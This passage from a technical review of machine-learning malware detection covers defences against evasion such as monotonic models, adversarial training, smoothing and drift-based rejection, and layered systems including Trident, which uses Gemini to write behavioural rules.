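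The improvements to Neurlux and to the sandbox-trained model are therefore probably real, but the endpoint-trained model's gain could be luck. Even if the measured gain is accurate, it is smaller than the gain from half a doubling of the endpoint training data. All of these comparisons use a false positive rate of 1%, so they don't show whether the remedies help at the rate of one in a million that Trizna considers necessary for live telemetry.

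### Later work

No other group has publicly improved on these results. In January 2026, the leaderboard still listed only the models that Kaya and colleagues had submitted in March 2025.

Research on invariant features has continued, but mostly to address concept drift and in models that examine a program's code. *Revisiting Concept Drift in Windows Malware Detection* uses *adversarial domain adaptation* to update a detector with only a few new samples. A second network learns to predict from the embedding whether a sample is old or new. The encoder is trained to prevent this prediction while still allowing the classifier to detect malware, so it has to drop features that work only for old malware. Kaya and colleagues ran a similar test on their embeddings after training, predicting which sandbox a sample came from, whereas this method makes the test part of training.

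*HYDRA* (2026) applies domain adaptation to Android malware, using graphs of the code within each function and of the calls between functions. It argues that most defences against drift react too late, because relabelling and retraining start only after unfamiliar samples appear. *TIF* (2025), also on Android, trains for features that stay stable over time. It notes that features common to all malware are hard to find because malware consists of many families of very unequal size, a difficulty that would apply to behavioural detectors too. TIF therefore gives each class several reference points in the embedding space, so that unrelated families do not have to be placed close together.

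These methods might transfer to traces, but the published tests provide little evidence about behaviour variability because they use graphs of a program's code, which are the same on every machine. Adversarial adaptation from sandbox to endpoint would also be complicated by the difference in malware proportions, since about 74% of the Tencent training samples are malware, compared with 3% of the endpoint samples. An encoder that made the two collections indistinguishable would have to give many benign endpoint programs the same embeddings as sandbox malware. A vendor would first have to balance the classes, which requires labels for the endpoint samples.

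Saul and colleagues use a language model to choose features because it can interpret what an action means. The model wrote 13,998 detection rules from one month of sandbox reports, and the researchers kept the 8,648 that passed their checks, including a check that each rule matched none of the 7,006 benign samples. On later months, the rules alone had a TPR of 94.2% at an FPR of 1.6%. The check against benign samples would not remove every sandbox artefact. For example, a rule that looked for the name "Spotify" would have passed it in VirusTotal's 2018 data, because the name occurred only in malware. To avoid writing such a rule, the language model would have to classify a music player as not suspicious. Saul and colleagues tested their rules only on sandbox reports.

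## Limiting what inserted actions can do

Training a model to treat two runs of a program alike helps with differences that arise in ordinary use, but an attacker can add actions to malware that are chosen to lower its score. Several defences limit how much added actions can lower the score. Most of the evidence for them comes from static detectors, and nobody appears to have tested any of them by running altered malware again. Re-running matters because an attack that works on a recorded trace may fail on the program's next run, as Digregorio and colleagues found. Tests on edited traces can therefore misjudge both attacks and defences.

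### Scores that can only rise

A detector is *monotonic* if adding an action to a trace can never lower its score. If the trace $x'$ contains everything in $x$, and possibly more, then

$$f(x') \ge f(x).$$

So if $x$ reaches the threshold $\tau$, $x'$ does too. An attacker can add any number of actions to malware that the detector flags, and the detector will still flag it.

A detector might use three features, each equal to 1 if the action occurs and 0 if not: the program sets itself to start with Windows ($x_1$), it rewrites many of the user's documents ($x_2$), and it creates an uninstaller ($x_3$). An ordinary detector might learn the score $0.4x_1 + 0.4x_2 - 0.3x_3$, because programs with an uninstaller are usually harmless. A monotonic detector cannot use a negative weight, so it might have the score $0.4x_1 + 0.4x_2$. The threshold is 0.65.

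| Trace | $(x_1, x_2, x_3)$ | Ordinary score | Monotonic score |
|---|---|---|---|
| Ransomware | (1, 1, 0) | 0.8, flagged | 0.8, flagged |
| Ransomware with an added uninstaller | (1, 1, 1) | 0.5, missed | 0.8, flagged |
| Harmless backup program | (1, 1, 1) | 0.5, passed | 0.8, false alarm |

The last row shows the cost. A monotonic detector has to ignore evidence that a program is benign, even when the evidence is genuine.

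Gimenez, Sivaprasad and Fritz (2025), in *Certifiably robust malware detectors by design*, call a detector robust if no change available to the attacker can turn a malware verdict into a benign one. They prove that a detector is robust if the attacker's changes can only increase the features and the detector is monotonic, meaning its score never falls when a feature increases. They also prove that every robust detector is equivalent to a monotonic one working on suitably transformed features.

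The condition on features is easy to violate. Counts of registry changes and of token pairs within each action meet the condition because they can only grow as a program does more. Registry changes as a share of all actions violate it because that share can shrink. Cutting a trace off after a fixed number of tokens, as Nebula does, also violates it because an added action can displace an existing one.

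The antivirus company Kaspersky has tested the idea on behaviour. In *Monotonic models for real-time dynamic malware detection*, Chistyakov, Lobacheva and colleagues (2018) trained neural networks on 2.9 million logs from the company's sandbox and tested them on 1.2 million more. Their best monotonic model had an AUC of 99.38%, against 99.9998% for the ordinary one. This means the ordinary model ranked a malicious log below a benign one in about two out of a million pairs, and the monotonic model did so in about 6,200. The study gives no TPR at a low FPR, where a difference like this could mean many more missed detections.

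The monotonic model did far better at judging programs while they were still running. A product that does this must score the log after each new line and act on the highest score so far. Measured this way on 1,000 logs, the ordinary model's AUC fell to 51%, which is close to guessing. The monotonic model's AUC stayed the same, because its highest score is always its latest. In one ransomware log, its score crossed the detection threshold after about 350 events, early enough to save the remaining files. The model's resistance to added actions follows from the mathematics, but Chistyakov and colleagues ran no attacks and did not examine how scores vary between runs.

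### ERDALT and other static detectors

Attackers can also replace one action with an equivalent one, which lowers one count while raising another. ERDALT, the framework that Gimenez and colleagues built on their proofs, learns to handle this from examples of attacks. For each example it calculates the change in the features, $\delta$, and it places a linear layer $L$ in front of a monotonic classifier. Training pushes the layer towards

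$$L(\delta) \ge 0$$

for every known change. If an attacker swaps one file-creating function for another, $\delta$ is $-1$ for the first count and $+1$ for the second. A layer that adds the two counts together gives 0, and the swap has no effect. The guarantee covers only changes like those in the training examples, so Gimenez and colleagues describe ERDALT as empirically robust, not certified.

They tested it on static features of Windows files. The table gives results for EMBER, a standard set of such features. The last column gives the share of 200 detected malware samples that the detector still caught no matter which of eight attacks was used.

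| Detector | AUC | Withstood all attacks |
|---|---|---|
| Ordinary neural network | 91.6% | 82.0% |
| Monotonic network without the linear layer | 87.4% | 71.5% |
| ERDALT | 93.0% | 96.0% |
| ERDALT with adversarial training | 85.5% | 100% |
| Random forest | 96.2% | 81.0% |
| Random forest without easily lowered features | 95.2% | 100% |

ERDALT's AUC is no lower than the ordinary network's, but it is 4.5 points below that of the best unprotected model (gradient-boosted trees, at 97.5%). Adding adversarial training stopped every attack but lowered the AUC by another 7.5 points. The monotonic network without the linear layer was easier to evade than the ordinary one, because many EMBER features are proportions that an attacker can lower. A random forest trained without the features that the known attacks could lower beat ERDALT on both measures, though without any proof of robustness. Even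 when no attack succeeds on 200 samples, the true evasion rate could still be about 1.5%.

*More Is Never Less* (Herzog, McFadden and Cavallaro, 2026) presents MalSets, a static Android malware detector that loses less performance from being monotonic than older designs do. An ordinary network adds up the contributions of all features, so harmless ones can cancel harmful ones. MalSets instead keeps only the largest value that any single feature produces on each of 200 internal measures, then combines these maxima with non-negative weights. None of five attacks evaded it. Its F1 score was 38.4%, about a fifth below the 48.1% of the same design without the monotonic last step. Both scores are low partly because the test apps were up to three years newer than the original training data. Three older designs lost between 23% and 65% of their F1 scores when made monotonic.

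### What happens when an action is missing

The monotonicity guarantee applies only when one trace is the other with actions added, which is rarely true of two runs of the same program. Suppose the ransomware in the example lacks the rights on one machine to set itself to start with Windows. Its trace is $(0, 1, 0)$, and both detectors score it 0.4 and miss it, although it still rewrites the user's documents. If it recognises a sandbox and stops at once, the trace is $(0, 0, 0)$ and the score is 0. Failed runs, evasion and ordinary variation all remove actions, and monotonicity does not protect against this.

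It does promise something weaker about a second run. If $x$ and $y$ are traces of the same sample, $y$ contains everything the two share, so

$$f(y) \ge f(x \cap y).$$

A vendor can count on catching the second run if the shared actions alone reach the threshold. Much of what malware does on one machine does not recur on others, and nobody has measured how often the shared actions would be enough.

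A monotonic detector gives an empty trace the lowest possible score, so it cannot learn the false rule that short traces indicate malware. But monotonicity also makes short malware traces very hard to catch, because if a benign trace contains every action in a malicious one, the detector must score the benign trace at least as high. Herzog and colleagues found that this affected 32% of their Android malware when the detector used 10,000 feature strings, and 3% when it used every string. The behavioural detectors that Kaya and colleagues tested had an equally limited vocabulary, and many endpoint traces are very short, so the problem could well be serious for those detectors.

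ERDALT would not solve it either. Gimenez and colleagues leave behavioural detectors to future work, but the difficulty follows from their condition. Suppose that going from one ordinary run, A, to another, B, changes the features by $\delta$. Going from B to A then changes them by $-\delta$. To withstand both changes, the layer needs $L(\delta) \ge 0$ and $-L(\delta) \ge 0$, which is possible only if $L(\delta) = 0$. As in the strictest form of invariant learning, the layer would have to ignore every difference between the runs, including any malicious action that occurs in only one of them.

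### Adversarial training

*Adversarial training* adds altered malware, correctly labelled, to the training data. It does not guarantee protection against alterations the model has not seen. In *Defense Methods Against Adversarial Examples for Recurrent Neural Networks*, Rosenberg, Shabtai and colleagues (2019) list this limitation and the resources needed for retraining as main weaknesses.

Results from static tests differ on how well it works. In experiments by Gimenez and colleagues, it left the AUC of tree-based detectors at about 97.6%, and roughly 95% of samples withstood the attacks. However, the training examples and the attacks came from the same software package. *Evaluating the Robustness of Adversarial Defenses in Malware Detection Systems* (Jafari and Shameli-Sendi, 2025) presents a new attack on Android detectors. With unlimited changes allowed, it evaded two adversarially trained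 models 99.45% and 96.62% of the time. Against a third defence, 15 earlier attacks had success rates below 17%, while the new attack reached 94.56%. These are worst cases, because the researchers edited lists of features and did not build working apps, but they are still a good reason to distrust robustness figures based only on older attacks.

In *An Adversarial Robust Behavior Sequence Anomaly Detection Approach*, Zhan, Tan and colleagues (2025) compared several defences for behavioural detectors on recorded traces of Android apps. They inserted generated, benign-looking actions amounting to 5% to 40% of a sequence. The table gives the true positive rate (TPR) for malicious sequences.

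| Defence | 5% inserted | 20% inserted | 40% inserted |
|---|---|---|---|
| None (recurrent network) | 93.1% | 79.7% | 60.7% |
| Sequence squeezing | 94.3% | 81.9% | 71.9% |
| Adversarial training | 96.7% | 87.1% | 77.1% |
| Counts of critical actions (GuardOL) | 93.5% | 91.5% | 89.5% |
| Critical-behaviour learning | 96.9% | 93.5% | 90.2% |

The classifiers judged fixed-length pieces of traces rather than whole programs, and the study does not set a common FPR, so these rates are not comparable with the endpoint results. They do show that adversarial training slows the decline without stopping it. *A Practical Adversarial Attack against Sequence-based Deep Learning Malware Classifiers* (Tan, Zhan and colleagues, 2025) reports a more careful attack that did better against adversarial training, with a success rate of 60.6% on Android traces, which were also edited.

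### Grouping similar actions

*Sequence squeezing*, introduced by Rosenberg and colleagues, merges actions with similar meanings. For example, Windows has two versions of the function that sends a web request, and malware uses one more often than the other. The method represents each function as a vector, groups functions whose vectors are close together, and replaces every member of a group with one representative. The classifier then receives the same input whichever version the program calls, and does not need retraining. A large difference between the classifier's scores before and after merging can also indicate manipulation.

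Rosenberg and colleagues report that their defences reduced an attack's success rate from 99.9% to as little as 15%. Later results are much weaker. In Zhan and colleagues' comparison, squeezing had a lower TPR than adversarial training at every level of insertion, and Tan and colleagues' attack succeeded against squeezing 61.2% of the time. This is unsurprising, because squeezing merges equivalent actions, which prevents substitution but doesn't stop an attacker from adding an action from a different, harmless group.

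Grouping might still help with ordinary variation, when a program achieves the same result in different ways on different machines. The 2018 endpoint traces already provide some of this benefit because they record high-level actions instead of individual system calls.

### Learning from critical groups of actions

Zhan and colleagues' method discards most of the trace before classifying it, with the aim of removing irrelevant inserted actions. It first searches unaltered traces for short sequences that separate malware from benign software well, such as opening, reading and closing a file. In a new trace, it keeps only the actions that belong to one of these *behaviour units*, even if other actions occur between them, and a transformer classifies what remains.

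With 40% of actions inserted, the F1 score was 92.3%, compared with 98.3% on unaltered traces. The paper attributes much of this robustness to learning the relations between units. But GuardOL, which only counts the critical actions that the same method selects, scored 91.1%, and its score fell less between 5% and 40% insertion (2.2 points, compared with 4.8). Selecting the right actions seems to matter more than using a sophisticated model afterwards.

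The attack in these tests did not take the defence into account, and Tan and colleagues did not include critical-behaviour learning among the defences they attacked. Zhan and colleagues also did not rerun altered programs. Missing actions could be a particular problem, because the method keeps a unit only if all its actions are present. If each of three actions occurs in 90% of runs, independently of the others, the complete unit occurs in $0.9^3 \approx 73\%$ of runs.

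Zhan and colleagues also trained on apps from 2013 and tested on apps from the next four years, which gave an average F1 score of 71.9%. This test classified whole apps, so its results are not strictly comparable with the insertion results, but several years of ordinary change appear to have lowered performance more than the insertions did.

### Certified smoothing

*Randomised smoothing* classifies many randomly altered copies of an input and takes a majority vote. If the vote is lopsided enough, a small change to the input cannot reverse it, and a formula gives the size of change that is safe. Giri, Nicolazzo and colleagues (2026), in *Towards Certified Malware Detection*, applied this to static features of Windows files. Their copies set some groups of features to zero and add random noise to others. With noise of size $\sigma$ and a cautious estimate $p$ of the winning side's share of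 the vote, the certified radius is

$$R = \sigma\,\Phi^{-1}(p).$$

In their example, 90 of 100 copies are classified as malware. They set $p$ to 0.78 to allow for chance, and with $\sigma = 0.3$ the radius is about 0.23. If the features were raw counts of actions, adding a single action would move the input by 1, more than four times the radius.

The formula also comes from a method that adds noise to every feature. Giri and colleagues add it to only some, so it is doubtful that the proof applies to their method. Their experiments provide little evidence about attackers. When a tool rewrote the malware files, the TPR was 99.80% without smoothing and 99.86% with it. Smoothing made a clear difference only when they also added random noise, and the smoothed model had trained on similar noise. With noise in 10% of the feature groups, the TPR was 94.8% without smoothing and 99.9% with it. With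 noise in 40%, it was 84.1% without smoothing and 99.6% with it.

*Certified Adversarial Robustness of Machine Learning-based Malware Detectors via (De)Randomized Smoothing* (2024) describes a version for static detectors that read a file's raw bytes. This version classifies chunks of the file and certifies the verdict against content insertion, which is closer to what an attacker would do.

No one appears to have published a test of smoothing on behaviour traces. Gimenez and colleagues mention one certification scheme for behavioural detectors, but object that it covers only small changes and malware authors can make large ones. Smoothing that took a vote over copies of a trace, each with random actions removed, would at least train the detector on incomplete traces, which monotonicity does not do. But real gaps are seldom random. When a remote server is down, for example, every action that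 depends on it disappears at once.

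## Combining detectors and deferring uncertain cases

After every change to its training, the best detector in Kaya and colleagues' study still missed about half of the malware on users' machines. A vendor can accept this error rate and change how it uses the detector's verdict, either withholding it when a trace is too unfamiliar or combining it with evidence from the file itself.

### Withholding the verdict on unfamiliar traces

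A *drift detector* scores how much a trace differs from the training data, and the system withholds its prediction if the score is too high. Researchers call this *rejection*, although the system rejects the prediction, not the program.

Yang, Lie and Papernot, in *Empirical Analysis of Evasion and Poisoning Against Malware Data Drift Detection*, describe two common ways to compute the score. CADE places samples of the same class close together in an embedding space and measures how far a new sample lies from the centre of the nearest class. Transcendent compares the new sample with known members of its predicted class. If $a$ measures how unlike the rest of the class the new sample is, and $a_1, \dots, a_n$ are the same measure for $n$ known members, then its *credibility* is

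$$p = \frac{|\{i : a_i \ge a\}|}{n}.$$

Suppose the model calls a trace malware, but only 3 of 100 known malware traces are at least as unusual. The verdict's credibility is then $p = 0.03$, so a system that requires at least 0.05 would withhold it.

Kaya and colleagues used a third method, ReAct. An unfamiliar input can produce a few very large values inside a neural network that can make its prediction look confident. ReAct caps these values before the network computes its score, which makes low confidence a better sign of an unfamiliar input. The researchers trained a pair-counting model on Tencent's sandbox traces, tuned ReAct to reject a fixed share of test traces from that sandbox, and then applied it to endpoint traces.

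| Rejected in Tencent's sandbox | Endpoint malware rejected | Endpoint benign traces rejected | TPR on accepted endpoint traces |
|---|---|---|---|
| None | 0% | 0% | 16.7% |
| 5% | 31.1% | 20.5% | 20.2% |
| 15% | 67.7% | 46.4% | 25.6% |

The TPR rises, but only on the traces that remain. As a share of all endpoint malware, the detector now catches

$$(1-0.677) \times 0.256 \approx 8.3\%,$$

half as much as before. False alarms also fall by nearly half, to about 0.54% of all benign traces. But a stricter threshold would normally achieve a trade-off at least this good without rejecting anything. Rejection is therefore useful here only if someone or something else can judge the rejected traces better.

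In the earlier endpoint example, 915 of the 10,000 undecided samples are malware. If each sample has one trace, the system would withhold its verdict on about 620 malicious and 4,200 benign samples. Only 13% of these rejected samples would be malware, compared with 9% of the original 10,000, so rejection barely raises the proportion of malware. Yang and colleagues assume that analysts can check 500 of about 6,200 files in a month, or 8%. Here, they would have to check 48%.

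Most of these cases would have to go to another automatic system, such as a sandbox or a second model. The program is already running on a customer's machine, so the product needs a default action while it waits for a verdict. Letting unfamiliar programs run allows infections to continue, but suspending them interrupts nearly half of the benign programs that reach this stage.

Rejection worked much better between the two sandboxes. Rejecting 22% of the malware traces from VirusTotal's sandbox raised the Tencent-trained model's TPR there from 70.4% to 79.2%.

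### Errors on files that look familiar

Rejection also assumes that a model's errors lie mostly among the inputs it is least sure about. Herzog, Eusebi and Cavallaro (2025), in *On the Reliability and Stability of Selective Methods in Malware Classification Tasks*, tested this for sixteen confidence scores on Android malware, over 30 months ending in December 2024. Each month they selected the 400 apps with the most uncertain predictions, an average of 11.7% of the new apps. A random selection of that size would contain 11.7% of the errors. With the best score, the selected apps contained 30.6% of the errors, so more than two thirds were among the apps the system would have accepted.

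Herzog and colleagues ranked apps by confidence, using CADE's distance score. The 1% that looked most familiar, and so ranked highest, had an error rate of 16.8%, about twice the average for all apps.

Withholding verdicts lowered the F1 score on the remaining apps for nine of the sixteen confidence scores, because it removed correct malware detections faster than errors. This can happen when a detector flags most malware by a narrow margin. The effect depended heavily on the confidence score used. With the same predictions from one classifier, one score lowered F1 by 13.3 points and another raised it by 4.1. All four versions of Transcendent raised F1, by 6 to 7 points. These figures exclude reviewers' decisions on the withheld apps, so a vendor with good reviewers could still gain overall.

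The workload was also hard to control. The researchers reset each threshold every month so that it would have withheld 400 apps a month over the previous half year. In practice, the thresholds withheld between 8.9% and 23.6% of new apps on average, depending on the score.

These classifiers used static features, which are the same on every machine. A system that uses execution traces could accept a program on one computer and reject it on another. Nobody appears to have measured how often this happens.

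### Slow drift and an immediate shift

Drift detectors are better suited to the gradual change they were designed for, where a vendor can use an alarm to decide when to retrain. The simplest alarm would track the malware detector's error rate, but *Detecting Concept Drift in Evolving Malware Families Using Rule-Based Classifier Representations* (2026) points out that this requires true labels, which usually arrive late for malware.

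In *Concept Drift Detection and Adaptive Retraining of Malware Classification Models*, Berruz Chungata, Jureček and colleagues (2026) look for changes in the data itself. One of their methods draws a boundary around earlier samples and tracks the ratio of new samples outside it to those inside. In 400 experiments, they compared models that were never retrained, retrained on a fixed schedule, or retrained only after a change was detected. Models retrained after a detected change were nearly as accurate as those retrained on a schedule and needed fewer retrainings.

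Alharbi and Syed (2026), in *Drift-Aware Explainable Prioritization for Windows PE Malware Forensic Triage*, propose separate alarms for individual files and for time periods. A file flagged as unfamiliar goes to manual review, while a change across a whole week's files prompts a reassessment of the model. The design uses static features, but separating the two alarms would be useful for traces too.

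If a detector trained on sandbox traces were deployed on endpoints, the weekly alarm would go off in the first week and probably every week after that, because sandboxes and endpoints differ from the start. Retraining on newer sandbox traces would not remove that difference. A vendor would do better to train on endpoint traces and use earlier endpoint traces as the reference for the alarm.

### Trident

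Trident, which Saul and colleagues presented in May 2026, combines behavioural rules with a static model. A language model writes the rules and judges difficult cases. The researchers collected sandbox reports for 50,090 malicious and 40,803 benign Windows programs from a public dataset. They trained on programs from September 2019 or earlier and tested on programs from the following twelve months. They also used the first of those months for tuning.

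Google's Gemini 3 Pro read the report on each of the 4,307 malware samples in the training data. It picked out behaviours that distinguished the sample from benign software and wrote a rule for each behaviour as a query that can run on any report.

The researchers kept a rule only if it matched no benign training sample, matched the malware it came from, finished within five minutes and ran without errors on more than 90% of the files. About 38% of the rules failed at least one of these tests. For example, Gemini considered it suspicious that one program changed the computer's internet proxy settings, but a rule based on this matched 158 of the 7,006 benign training samples (2.3%), so the researchers rejected it.

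Because Gemini wrote rules for each sample separately, many rules described the same behaviour. The researchers sorted the surviving rules into 2,396 groups and counted how many groups matched each new report. The rules classify a report as "benign" if no group matches, "uncertain" if one to six match, and "malicious" if more than six match.

The static model, a set of decision trees, gives a second verdict based on features of the file. If this differs from the rules' verdict, Gemini gives a third based on the sandbox report, and the majority decides. A tie is possible only when the rules' verdict is uncertain. The file is then labelled malicious if the static model's probability of malware is at least 0.99 when Gemini's verdict is benign, or at least 0.5 when Gemini's verdict is malicious.

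Suppose the static model gives a file a probability of 0.70 and three rule groups match. The static verdict is "benign" because 0.70 is below the usual cut-off of 0.983, while the rule verdict is "uncertain". If Gemini classifies the file as malicious, the verdicts are tied, so Trident uses a lower cut-off of 0.5 and flags the file. Such ties accounted for 1.2% of the decisions.

The table gives averages over the test months. Recall is another name for the TPR.

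| Detector | Recall | FPR |
|---|---|---|
| Behavioural rules alone | 94.2% | 1.60% |
| Rules, with Gemini judging uncertain cases | 93.6% | 0.24% |
| Static model | 93.6% | 0.10% |
| Static model with monthly retraining | 95.8% | 0.08% |
| Trident | 96.4% | 0.03% |

Trident raised about ten false alarms on some 33,800 benign test programs. Its false positive rate stayed below 0.1% in eleven of the twelve months.

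Voting works best when the components make different mistakes. The static model missed 6.4% of malware and the rules missed 5.8%. Gemini missed 3.8% in a separate test on 500 malicious reports. If these misses were independent, a simple majority vote of the three would miss about 0.8%. Trident missed 3.6%, so its components must often miss the same files, as might be expected when the rules and Gemini use the same sandbox report.

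The rules' main advantage was stability. The static model's F1 score fell from 0.975 to 0.91 over the year, while Trident's was 0.975 at both the start and the end. For malware families in the training data, the static model missed less than 5% of samples in each of the first nine months but about 15% in the last two. The rules, with Gemini classifying uncertain cases, missed between 3% and 7% throughout the year. They also missed fewer samples from new families than the static model did in eleven of the twelve months. Saul and colleagues attribute this to malware's behaviour changing more slowly than its files.

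However, Gemini's training data may have included descriptions of this malware, because the dataset was public years before the model appeared. To check, the researchers collected 4,896 malware samples first seen in 2026, more than a year after the model's knowledge cutoff. They used a newer Gemini version with the same cutoff to write rules from 4,307 of the samples and tested these rules on the other 589. Recall was 93.9%, almost the same as the 94.2% on the older malware.

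This is good evidence that the rules don't depend on memorised samples, but weaker evidence about how Trident would perform today. The researchers had no benign programs from 2026, so they could not measure a current FPR. They also tested only the rules, and did not follow the same rules through later months.

### When the sandbox report is nearly empty

The rules mostly missed malware with short sandbox reports, which can result from evasion or a crash. The static model doesn't need the program to run, and adding it reduced the share of missed malware from 6.4% to 3.6%.

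The voting procedure limits how far the static model can help. A nearly empty report matches no rules, and Trident counts this as a "benign" verdict. Even if the static model classifies the file as malware with high confidence, Gemini then casts the deciding vote based on the same nearly empty report. Counting very short reports as "uncertain" could let a confident static verdict prevail, but this is untested and might raise the FPR.

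Empty reports may be far more common than in Trident's results. Andam and colleagues used a single sandbox, in which only about a quarter of the malware did enough to analyse. Their detector caught 98.1% of the malware in a test set drawn from that quarter, but the rate would be about 26% if the discarded malware counted as missed. It also flagged 16 of the 109 benign programs in the test set. Saul and colleagues could use reports from seven sandboxes, which may be why fewer of theirs were empty.

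A vendor could also try to obtain a fuller report. When Sui and colleagues ran a public collection of 228 evasion checks in four major sandboxes, 17 succeeded against at least one sandbox. Their bypass rules could recover some of the hidden behaviour, but the method is so slow that a vendor could use it only on the few files its other detectors leave undecided.

Trident's performance on endpoints is unknown because every test used sandbox reports. Sandbox runs are too slow to check ordinary files before customers open them. A vendor could apply the rules to endpoint traces instead, but ordinary computers produce benign behaviour that the filtering never covered. The test malware also came from a public collection rather than from the harder files that remain after a product's earlier checks.

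The rules might still transfer to endpoints better than a conventional model, because a language model's general knowledge could keep sandbox artefacts such as the name "Spotify" out of them. But good sandbox results cannot confirm this, since Neurlux did well in the sandbox and far worse on endpoints.

### Language models as judges

Gemini alone raised too many false alarms from sandbox reports, and filtered rules reduced them. However, *MARS* (Choi, 2026) found that giving a language model a less direct role can also make results worse. It tested six models on 1,195 Windows and Linux programs. Each model gave direct verdicts and, separately, listed claims about each program, such as "contacts a suspicious address", for which a fixed formula added up points. Direct verdicts were more accurate for all six models, by 3.7 to 20.9 percentage points.

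The results most likely differ because the researchers checked the intermediate step differently. Saul and colleagues tested every rule on thousands of benign programs and discarded the bad ones. Choi set the points for each kind of claim by hand and used 197 programs to choose the cut-off between benign and suspicious. The evidence also differed, because Choi's main test used only static information.

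Direct verdicts depended heavily on the model. On Windows programs, the models raised alerts for 76.7% to 99.3% of malware and 0.3% to 18.5% of benign programs. A small conventional classifier that used only five simple properties, including file size and whether the file had a digital signature, did slightly better than the average of the six models. Good results on this collection are therefore weak evidence that a language model understands behaviour.

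*Quantifiable Uncertainty* (2026) applies rejection to language models. Several models classify the same file, and the system withholds its verdict if they disagree too much. In the paper's example, a conventional static model classified a new variant of the LockBit ransomware as benign with 99.2% confidence. Three language models labelled it "suspicious", "benign" and "malicious", so the system withheld its verdict. Withholding the verdict avoids a confident mistake, but someone must still decide about the file. Disagreement also may not reveal missing evidence, since all the models could reasonably find nothing wrong with an empty report.

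### Thresholds in a layered system

Trident needs a sandbox report for every file, whereas the layered pipeline that Ponte and colleagues built sends only files with a malware probability between $\delta$ and $1-\delta$ to the behavioural stage.

The researchers tried twelve values of $\delta$ between 0.0001 and 0.037. At the smallest value, a file with a probability of 0.02 goes on to the behavioural stage. At the largest, the system declares it benign without running it. If the static model forwards a share $r$ of the files it receives, the average decision takes roughly

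$$0.26 + 8.1\,r$$

seconds, using the measured times for static features and emulation. Forwarding half of the files takes about 4.3 seconds on average, and forwarding 2% takes about 0.4.

Ponte and colleagues compared 37 configurations, including the one with a single cut-off, and adjusted each to an FPR of about 1%. They trained the behavioural model either on all the available reports or only on those for files that the static model would forward. With the largest $\delta$, this filtering cut the training set from 67,611 reports to 3,373.

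| Configuration | Main advantage | Main cost |
|---|---|---|
| Single cut-off | Most robust to altered files overall | At least 4 seconds per decision |
| Two cut-offs, medium $\delta$, full training | Fast, and nearly as robust | At least 100 hours to prepare and train |
| Two cut-offs, medium $\delta$, filtered training | A compromise on all measures | Less robust |
| Two cut-offs, largest $\delta$, filtered training | Fastest to train, with a TPR of about 96% | Easiest route past the whole system |

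On ordinary files, the TPR fell as the static model forwarded more of them, because the behavioural model was less accurate. A vendor that considered only accuracy and speed would therefore choose a large $\delta$ and rarely use the behavioural model.

Tests with malware that had been deliberately altered, without changing what the programs did, favoured a different choice. With a large $\delta$, an altered file could receive a probability low enough for the system to pass it without running it. The behavioural stage did little to stop the altered files that reached it unless its model had been trained on the full dataset. The model trained on 3,373 reports stopped almost none of them. Altered files also slowed the system, because more of them needed emulation. The signature stage stopped about 75% of the attacks on the single cut-off system when the attacker didn't know the signatures, but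 about 25% when the attacker did.

Forwarding a file is worthwhile only if the behavioural stage classifies that kind of file more accurately than the static model does. The best $\delta$ therefore depends on the behavioural stage's accuracy in use. Ponte and colleagues measured that accuracy in an emulator. The best $\delta$ could be quite different on endpoints, where behavioural detectors miss far more malware.

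Their measurements also leave out files that the emulator could not run. The emulator produced usable reports for only about 78,000 of the 100,000 training files, and the researchers excluded failed files from the tests as well. A live product has to classify such files. Treating them all as benign would let through malware that crashes the emulator, while treating them all as malicious would flag harmless programs that the emulator cannot handle.
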